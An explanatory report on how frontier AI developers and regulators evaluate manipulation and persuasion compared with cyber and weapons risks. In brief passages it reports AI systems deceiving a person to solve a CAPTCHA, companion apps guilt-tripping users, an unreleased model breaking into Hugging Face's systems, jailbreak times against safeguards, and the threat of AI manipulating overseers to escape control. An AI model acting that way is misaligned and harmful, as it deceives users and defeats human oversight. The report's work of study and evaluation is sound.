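# Why Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Test Manipulation of People Less Than Technical Exploits

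## Dangerous capabilities, persuasion and manipulation defined

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on software, and work a model carries out on its own, while few check whether a model can manipulate a person.

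As early as 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) listed nine dangerous capabilities, with separate entries for deception and for "persuasion and manipulation". The deception entry covers skills used in lying, such as constructing false statements that people believe, predicting how a lie will affect the listener, and keeping track of what to hold back. The persuasion entry is closer to a list of results, such as shifting people's beliefs, including towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not, including unethical acts. The other seven capabilities are cyber-offence, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's systems and keeping copies of itself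 running).

The same paper put "extreme" risk at the level of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Its examples of disruption include a significant erosion of public discourse, so evaluators had reason to consider persuasion from the start. Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, described developers' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It listed weapons, cyber operations and autonomous AI research as the typical subjects, and said that some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. That summary does not include persuasion in general.

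### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what steps they would take, and what currently stops them. In the Forum's example, biologists think a novice who wants a biological weapon will get stuck for lack of laboratory skill, so the evaluator tests whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. The Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. A cheaper method compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer judged safe to release. The most expensive method is a threat simulation, in which people carry out a mock version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without it.

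Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, for example by prompting it better, giving it tools or removing its trained refusals. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model's refusal to write malware does not show whether it could write it. Success in a test is good evidence of a capability, but failure may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that names psychological manipulation among the capabilities worth eliciting, states that tests cannot yet rule out a harmful capability.

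The evaluator then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level at which extra safeguards become necessary. Thresholds come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Some frameworks attach a set of safeguards to each threshold, while others call for an assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The developer reports its test results in a system card (or model card) published with the model.

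A model that recites a procedure found in any university library scores high on total capability but gives an attacker almost no extra help. Threat simulations measure this extra help directly by comparing how often people succeed with and without the model. This comparison is awkward for manipulation because swindlers are already skilled. A model that persuades no better than a competent swindler doesn't help him in a single conversation, but it helps him a great deal if he wants to hold ten thousand conversations at once or work in a language he doesn't speak. Whoever writes the threat model has to decide which kind of help counts.

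### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability also differs from propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as "the behaviors it may exhibit in completing those tasks". A person can know how to pick locks and never do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (holding forth on matters one knows nothing about). Among models of similar capability, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. When applied to manipulation, propensity has the narrower meaning of how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work.

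Shevlane and colleagues built their scheme on this division, separating tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of propensity, which they called "alignment" tests. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its goals differ from its developer's. This works well for a weapons recipe, where the terrorist supplies the bad intent. It works less well for manipulation, because a model can manipulate its ordinary users without any attacker being involved, so its propensities matter as well as its capabilities.

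### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

The most developed definitions for this field come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group based largely at Google DeepMind. To illustrate them, suppose Ana wants Ben, who controls the budget, to approve an invoice.

- If she shows him the contract and the delivery note, she is using **rational persuasion**, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.
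- If she tells him that everyone in the office thinks he is the problem, she is using **manipulation**. She exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to degrade his decision-making.
- If the delivery note is a forgery, that is **deception**, a special case of manipulation that works by planting a false belief.
- If she threatens to have him beaten up, that is **coercion**: an incentive he cannot realistically resist.

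**Persuasion** covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. It includes any influence intended to change a belief or an action and that the target could, at least in theory, resist. It does not include coercion.

**Social engineering**, a term from computer security, overlaps with all of these. It means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information, money or approval. An act counts as social engineering because of what the attacker obtains, and as manipulation because of how it affects the victim's reasoning. Ana's forged note is both, as is an episode cited by El-Sayed and colleagues in which a language model posed as a visually impaired human so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out) for it.

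The "mechanisms" in the paper's title are the psychological routes by which a model's output persuades. They fall into six groups, which the paper ranks by risk of harm. Deception and "manipulative strategies", such as gaslighting, scapegoating and fearmongering, rank highest. Rapport, human-like self-presentation, and changes to how choices are laid out, such as defaults and anchoring, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, and it can improve advice, for example when a suggestion to take a break from work takes account of someone's history of burnout. It becomes dangerous when it makes another technique work better, as when a model uses fear on a person already prone to anxiety.

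These categories overlap. The paper describes coercion in language as forceful and threatening talk, but it also lists threats among the manipulative strategies. It acknowledges, too, that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and gives the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

### Process harm and outcome harm

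Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is injury to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. On this account, it occurs whenever someone manipulates them, whatever they then do. Outcome harm is any bad result of the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give a carer good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to.

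In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both process harm and outcome harm. For process harm, they measured propensity, the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubt about one's surroundings, raising doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A model judge, meaning a language model that scores a conversation, counted these replies. For outcome harm, they measured efficacy, which is how far talking to the model changed people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group who read static information cards.

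Efficacy is a loose proxy for harm. It counts every change of mind, including those produced by honest argument, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. It also counts changes that hurt nobody, since researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on volunteers. Propensity has the opposite weakness, because a model may use guilt and fear without any effect. In their experiments, one measure did not consistently predict the other, so a test of only one cannot replace a test of both.

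### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot argues honestly, but from sources that are wrong, that a rent freeze in some city brought rents down. It sets out its sources calmly and answers objections. This is not manipulation under the 2026 definition, which requires someone to circumvent the listener's reasoning "deliberately". The 2024 definition doesn't include that word. It covers output that misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a decision, which a confident falsehood arguably does. The 2024 paper does point to a distinction between lying, holding a mistaken belief, and asserting something false with no forethought or ill will, and on that view only the lie is deception. It is unclear which of the three describes a chatbot's error. A judge looking for the eight cues would find none, but the efficacy score would record that the user's mind had changed. Even a scrupulously accurate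 chatbot could count as manipulative under the 2024 definition if it gives only one side, since cherry-picking is on the 2024 list of mechanisms.

An accounts clerk gets a message from someone posing as the finance director, saying that a supplier will cancel unless a payment goes out within the hour. The deadline is invented. This case is easy to classify because it involves deception, manipulation and social engineering at once. It causes process harm even if the clerk refuses, and outcome harm if she pays. The case would be harder to classify if the deadline were real. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressing someone to decide by stressing a short timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. Despite the word "false", the definition doesn't require the deadline to be invented, so a true deadline, stressed hard enough, would also fit. A judge that sees only the conversation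 often cannot tell whether the deadline is real.

Their model judge was less accurate on borderline cues of this kind. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but its accuracy against human raters fell to 57% on a set with many edge cases. The human ratings were not a reliable benchmark either. In a small check on those harder examples, experts agreed with laypeople no better than chance, and with the model judge only slightly better than chance.

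*A companion app uses guilt to keep a user talking.* This happens daily. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with one of six tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or hinting at a secret. In follow-up experiments with 3,300 American adults, tactics like these raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment.

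An appeal to guilt is one of the eight cues, so the app is manipulating its user on the DeepMind account. Many philosophers, though, hold that manipulation must be hidden, and a guilt trip is easy to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses guilt trips as a counterexample to this view and describes two alternatives, that manipulation is trickery and that it is pressure short of coercion. The app fits the first because it induces guilt that the situation does not warrant, and the second because it makes leaving unpleasant.

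Researchers who build tests have the same dispute. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, includes "covert" in its definition, so an open plea to stay would count only if the commercial motive behind it makes the influence covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats hiddenness as one of several features, none of them required, and separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose view the encyclopedia describes, goes further and argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only greater or lesser resemblance to clear examples. If he is right, a better definition will not remove the hard cases, and an evaluator can only pick a list of techniques and say openly that it is a choice.

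Suppose an employee receives a phishing email that looks like a note from the payroll department and opens the attachment, which takes over the computer through a flaw in the document reader. The attachment is a technical exploit, an attack that succeeds by misusing a flaw in software or hardware. The note is deception and social engineering. The definitions classify each part but not the whole attack, which needed both. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and this one draws on at least two entries in their list. If an evaluator classifies the attack as cyber-offence and starts the test when the attachment opens, the score won't reflect the deception.

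El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definitions include text that a model writes and a human sends on word for word. Google DeepMind built its 2026 experiments on those definitions but covered only a model that does the manipulating itself, in conversation. The experiments therefore don't cover a criminal who has a model write the payroll note and then sends it.

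## What current safety frameworks and tests cover

Few developers other than Google DeepMind have promised to test for manipulation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' safety frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, and eleven covered cyberattacks or malware, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation. NVIDIA's had no capability thresholds for any risk, so Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve that had set a level of manipulative ability at which it would have to act.

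People who call manipulation underweighted can mean that developers test it less, that a bad result has weaker consequences, or that it gets less attention than the likely harm warrants. Readers can check the first two claims against published documents, but not the third, because it depends on how much harm manipulation could do, and a developer might have good reasons to test it less.

### Five developers compared

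The test counts in the table come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google's threshold comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the table gives the risks their frameworks covered in December 2025 instead of test counts.

Each benchmark, set of tasks, exercise by experts or study with volunteers counts as one test if the developer published a result for the model in question. The count excludes work by outside testers and xAI's tests of lying and flattery, which the company files under loss of control. Google does not separate biology from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its figure covers all four.

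| Developer | Source | Capability threshold for manipulation | Tests: manipulation / cyber / biology | People take part in manipulation tests | Manipulation test repeated at each release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, April 2026; Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Yes, marked "exploratory" | 2 / 2 / 5 | Yes, 610 | For each new frontier model; for later versions only after a large gain in capability |
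| xAI | xAI, April 2026 | None stated | 1 / 2 / 5 | No | Results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 |
| OpenAI | METR, December 2025 | No | Covers cyber and biology, not manipulation | Framework requires no test | Framework requires no test |
| Anthropic | METR, December 2025 | No | Covers cyber and biology, not manipulation | Framework requires no test | Framework requires no test |
| Meta | METR, December 2025 | No | Covers cyber and biology, not manipulation | Framework requires no test | Framework requires no test |

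A framework sets a minimum, so a developer may well test persuasion without having promised to. OpenAI tracked persuasion under its framework until it revised the framework in April 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that highly persuasive models carry risks but made no commitment about them, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. The policy's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction are much more specific. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

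xAI's single manipulation test is a word game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI devised. One model has to get another to say a codeword within fifteen turns without saying the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses what the word is. The opponent was Grok 3 Mini, a small model that xAI ran without its step-by-step reasoning. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at such a simple task.

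One game is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the same card, xAI describes the danger as large-scale disinformation and damage to a society's ability to tell what is true, and tricking a small model into saying a word is very different from either. The score is also odd because Grok 4.20 beat its predecessor, Grok 4, on seven of the eight biology, chemistry and cyber tests but scored lower in the word game (8%, down from 13%). The card doesn't explain the drop. xAI may have trained the newer model to be more honest (its rate of lying on a separate test fell from 43% to 27%), which could have made it worse at the game without making it less persuasive. If so, the game measured reluctance to deceive as well as ability.

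xAI gives a reason for its emphasis on biology, which is that biological weapons probably have the greatest potential scale of harm. Its five biology tests include troubleshooting virology experiments and interpreting figures from research papers, and the card sets each score beside a human baseline. It has no human baseline for manipulation.

Counting tests is a crude way to measure effort, though, because a multiple-choice benchmark that anyone can download counts as much as a study that required recruiting 610 people. Google looks more even-handed by page count than its row suggests. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the chapter on manipulation runs to fifteen pages, compared with twelve for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and seven for cyber. Page counts are crude too, but they show that not every developer treats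 manipulation as an afterthought.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not for manipulation. Version 3.0 added manipulation on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents this addition as a way of putting the company's earlier research on manipulative mechanisms into practice. Google had by then developed a new set of evaluations, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

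A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Each part of this narrows the scope:

- The change must be systematic and substantial, so persuading one person, or shifting many people a little, is not enough.
- It must happen in "identified" high-stakes contexts, which the framework does not list.
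- It must come about through interaction with the model. Someone who gets a scam email that a criminal wrote with the model's help seems to fall outside.
- The harm must be severe, and additional to what would happen in a world without generative AI.

The cyber threshold is no more exact. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", and the framework does not quantify "severe" for either risk. To fill in the gaps for cyber, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, broke each into phases, and asked specialists what resources each phase had required and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. For manipulation, it started from the scheme of El-Sayed and colleagues and concentrated on a few high-risk areas that its experts judged "least remote". Scores on the cyber tests therefore give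 some indication of the resources a real attack would require, but nothing comparable connects a changed opinion in an experiment to a quantity of harm.

Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, did not change the wording of the manipulation threshold. It also kept the label "exploratory", with a note that research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent" and that Google may change the threshold substantially. In version 3.0, misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) had the same provisional status. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine-learning research, so manipulation is now the only area whose threshold carries the label.

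The Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025 describes the tests. For the propensity test, Google had a second chatbot play a user facing a decision. For the efficacy test, it recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. For the 421 people in the adversarial condition, Google instructed the model to win them over to a set position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The 189 people in the control condition read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared people's opinions before and after, and checked whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

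Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and neither came near the alert threshold, a warning level that Google sets below the actual threshold so that it has time to act before a model reaches it. A test with groups of this size could easily miss a modest difference between two models, so the result is evidence against a large increase in persuasiveness but does not rule out a small one.

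Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found that it rarely produced overtly harmful answers. This test measured what the model would write, but not whether anyone would believe it.

After Akbulut and colleagues used these methods in a far larger study of 10,101 people, Google DeepMind (2026) described them in March as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. Under the framework, Google runs the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks whether capabilities have risen materially, and repeats the assessment only if the rise could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This rule covers every risk in the framework, but it probably weakens manipulation testing more, because general benchmark scores play a large part in the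 check and changes in training could make a model more persuasive without changing those scores.

### What a bad result leads to

OpenAI has committed not to release a model that reaches its "High" level in biology, chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta has committed to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. Neither framework covers manipulation, so an alarming score on a persuasion test would not oblige either company to act, though its staff might decide to. xAI does test for manipulation, but its model card gives no score at which Grok would count as too manipulative.

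On paper, Google DeepMind's framework attaches nearly the same consequences to manipulation as to weapons and cyber misuse. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google may release it to the public only after an internal review accepts a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends the same level of protection against model theft for all three kinds of misuse. Version 3.1 raised that level by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

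Google argues that still stronger protection is not needed for manipulation because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both claims could be checked, but the framework cites no evidence for either. Google's argument for cyber is similar, but it relies on automated defence rather than slower harm.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "tracked capability levels", which set off a lighter round of assessment and safeguards when a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Google set one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, welcomes these levels as a way of managing risks before they become severe. Manipulation has no tracked level, so a model that made ordinary fraud much more profitable,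 without reaching catastrophic scale, would not set off the lighter process. Cyber has none either, so this weakness in the framework is not specific to manipulation.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. This did not affect the threshold assessment, because Google DeepMind judges the threshold mainly by efficacy and saw no sign that the extra techniques made the model more effective. It says it focuses on efficacy because the framework concerns misuse and outcome harm. A model could therefore become more manipulative towards ordinary users without reaching the threshold, as long as it didn't also become better at changing their minds. Google DeepMind said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further mitigations.

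In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for earlier models, which took it past the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, so Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold itself, but kept safeguards in place anyway. Google also kept safeguards in place for weapons as a precaution, although the model had not passed the alert threshold for that area under the revised framework.

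The report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model that Google initially withheld from the public according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), shows a similar pattern. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on how well they cover dangerous requests and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Those sections deal with cyber and weapons but not manipulation, although the report has fifteen pages on how manipulative the model is. The manipulation results may explain the omission, since a developer has less reason to test safeguards against a danger it thinks is remote. It may also be that nobody knows what a good safeguard against manipulation would look like. A model can refuse to explain how to culture a virus, but if it refused to write persuasively, it could not help with ordinary tasks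 such as cover letters.

### Government and independent testers

Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than thirty frontier models since November 2023. Its work gives persuasion more weight than most company frameworks do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* opens the chapter on capabilities and risks by naming chemistry and biology, cyber, and persuasion as three domains critical to security and innovation, but the chapter gives results only for the first two. The report covers persuasion three chapters later under "societal impacts", alongside emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI agents in finance.

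The institute measured how far conversations with models of different sizes shifted people's political attitudes. It found that larger models were more persuasive and that training models to persuade increased the effect further. In separate research, it surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and ran two randomised trials on how people use AI to look up political questions. Few companies have published research on this scale.

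Persuasion lacks a yardstick like those the UK AI Security Institute has for other risks. In cyber, the institute grades tasks by the experience a person would need, from novice to an expert with more than ten years in the field, and reports that the best models complete apprentice-level tasks half the time. In biology, it compares models with people who hold PhDs. The report's headline chart shows these results alongside tests of how well models work on their own. The institute also publishes cyber results for individual models, as it did in 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such results show whether a new release has passed a known mark, while a finding that larger models tend to shift attitudes further does not give developers a mark to pass or fail.

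When the institute tried to jailbreak two models released six months apart, its experts needed ten minutes to find a reliable way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second's. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get around. The report suggests two reasons. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may target only one kind of misuse, and misuse may be easier to block without hindering ordinary users when the capability involved has few legitimate uses. The report gives no figure for manipulation, but persuasion has many legitimate uses, so by the second reason manipulation should be one of the harder kinds of misuse to guard against.

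The security startup Gray Swan classifies the risks differently in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models do on the company's safety tests. The tracker held 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in early December 2026. Gray Swan lists harmful manipulation as one of four catastrophic risks, along with chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control. It lists "security" as a general risk, with bias and data protection. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, likewise includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks.

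Gray Swan's benchmarks differ somewhat from dangerous-capability evaluations. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, which it has run on 54 models, measure how often a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards. Others, including one for sycophancy and one for "dark patterns" (design tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), measure how a model behaves while it works for a user. A low score on these suggests that the model has little propensity for such behavior, but does not show how well it could manipulate someone if a criminal told it to.

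### The law in Europe and California

The strongest pressure to test manipulation comes from the European Union. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition is wider than Google's threshold in one respect, because it does not require the victim to talk to the model.

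As METR quotes it, the Code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer that signs the Code and has no threshold for manipulation in its best-known framework therefore has to set one somewhere else. According to the GovAI commentary on version 3.1, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate compliance frameworks for the European and Californian rules. Their older frameworks therefore no longer show all their commitments. The Code is voluntary, however, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

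California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

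Manipulation is not on that list, but some cases could qualify under the crimes, which include theft by false pretences. A model that defrauded companies entirely on its own would qualify if it took more than a billion dollars in one incident, although fraud usually consists of many small thefts from many victims. If a gang used the same model to commit the same fraud, it would not qualify on those grounds, because people would be overseeing the model. A campaign that changed how millions of people voted, without injuring anyone or costing them property, would not meet the definition at all.

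## Whether manipulation meets the criteria for severe risk

California's definition of catastrophe excludes a campaign that changes millions of votes, and OpenAI similarly stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. There is a good case for that decision. Testing before release takes time and scarce experts, so a developer should reserve it for harms that are enormous, impossible without AI, and irreversible. A released pathogen fits that description. Propaganda and fraud are old, and they mostly work gradually, on people who can argue back, ask a friend or vote differently next time. Courts, banks, journalists and election officials already deal with them. A developer can also watch for them after release, when it can see how people use the model. Waiting until then is much riskier for biological weapons, because one missed case could be a disaster.

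Much of this is right, but it holds better for some kinds of manipulation than for others.

### How OpenAI tracked persuasion and then dropped it

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering.

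OpenAI graded persuasion by asking what level of human persuasion the model could turn out at almost no cost:

- Low: a poor-quality article.
- Medium: an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person. OpenAI thought this would already help scammers, much as hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce would.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
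- Critical: content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. The upper grades were vague, since it is hard to say what test would identify a country-wide change agent. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds for all four risks were speculative.

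Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
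- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model reaches the level of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

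OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. The sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that the criterion was severity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the only technical ground he could find for excluding them was the last criterion.

### Later documents

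OpenAI has not reversed the decision, but in May 2026 it included harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Manipulation is one of four risks the document covers from the EU's Code of Practice. The document's threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage or losses in a single incident. This is close to California's threshold and far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

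The document sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Immaturity alone doesn't explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control while calling most of them exploratory too. It is also hard to see how the omission meets the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, though the document is only a public summary and the full version may include tiers for manipulation.

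When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was also rewriting that framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, looked as if it might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover security, monitoring and alignment (making models behave as intended) but do not mention persuasion. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, according to its *Towards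 safety cases for frontier AI training*.

### Applying the criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion. The table gives such an assessment for three ways manipulation might cause severe harm, and for cyberattacks as a comparison.

| Case | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass political persuasion | Yes | Changes of opinion, but not their consequences | Only if deaths or economic damage follow | Yes, in cost and scale | Sometimes |
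| Automated fraud | Yes | In principle | Only if losses add up across victims | Yes, in cost and scale | At once for each victim, slowly in total |
| AI manipulating its overseers | Yes, through several uncertain steps | Mostly in simulation | Yes, if the model escapes control | Yes | Yes, if the model escapes control |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes at the Critical level, unclear at High | Yes, at High mainly in cost and scale | Often |

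### Mass political persuasion

Suppose a small, well-organised group uses a model to hold private conversations with five million voters before a close election, adapting each one to the voter. The harm could count as net new even though propaganda is old, because OpenAI's criterion takes account of scale, cost and who is doing it. In 2021, a national party could have paid canvassers to hold some of those conversations, but a small group could not have held all five million.

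Whether the case is severe enough depends on the definition used. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, but not a swung election itself. If the winner started a war, the deaths would count, but many other people's decisions would lie between the chatbot and the war. Shevlane and colleagues included serious disruption of the social and political order in their definition of extreme risk, so the case could qualify even if nobody died. No experiment can settle which definition is better, because the disagreement is about what to count as harm.

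Some political persuasion could kill people more directly. A campaign might convince people to refuse a vaccine during a deadly epidemic, or to attack a minority. OpenAI does not discuss such cases in its explanation for dropping persuasion. That explanation mainly covers political views, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and users' emotional well-being.

The reversibility premise initially seems stronger, because voters change their minds and elections are held regularly. Mowshowitz grants that the criterion has a sensible purpose, since a developer has less need to prevent a harm that society can deal with after it starts. But he objects that persuasion can remove the wish to deal with it. Unlike a fraud victim, who wants her money back, a convert doesn't usually want his old opinions back. Mowshowitz adds that a model at the old Critical level could presumably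 convince people that it wasn't, making the problem hard even to notice.

The strength of this objection depends on how persuasive models become. If a model is about as good as a skilled canvasser, the other side can use one too, and journalists, friends and events still influence the same voters. The objection is much stronger for a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Mowshowitz thinks the trouble starts well below that level, but he argues for this without measurements. Still, he seems right that the limits of today's models are a poor reason to leave a risk out of a preparedness framework, which exists to track risks before they become serious.

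### Automated fraud

Fraud is the most familiar of the three cases and the easiest to connect to a financial loss. A model could run thousands of romance or investment scams at once, in any language, and remember the details of each victim's life. OpenAI recognized an early form of this risk in 2023, when it rated help with typical scams at the Medium level.

Whether the harm counts as severe depends on which losses are added together. If each victim loses $10,000, it takes 20 million victims to reach $200 billion. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify whether losses must come from one event, one criminal group or one year. A model that made fraud much cheaper could conceivably bring losses across the whole economy to that level, but almost no gang would reach it alone. The 2026 document refers to a single incident, but its threshold is only a billion dollars, or 100,000 such victims.

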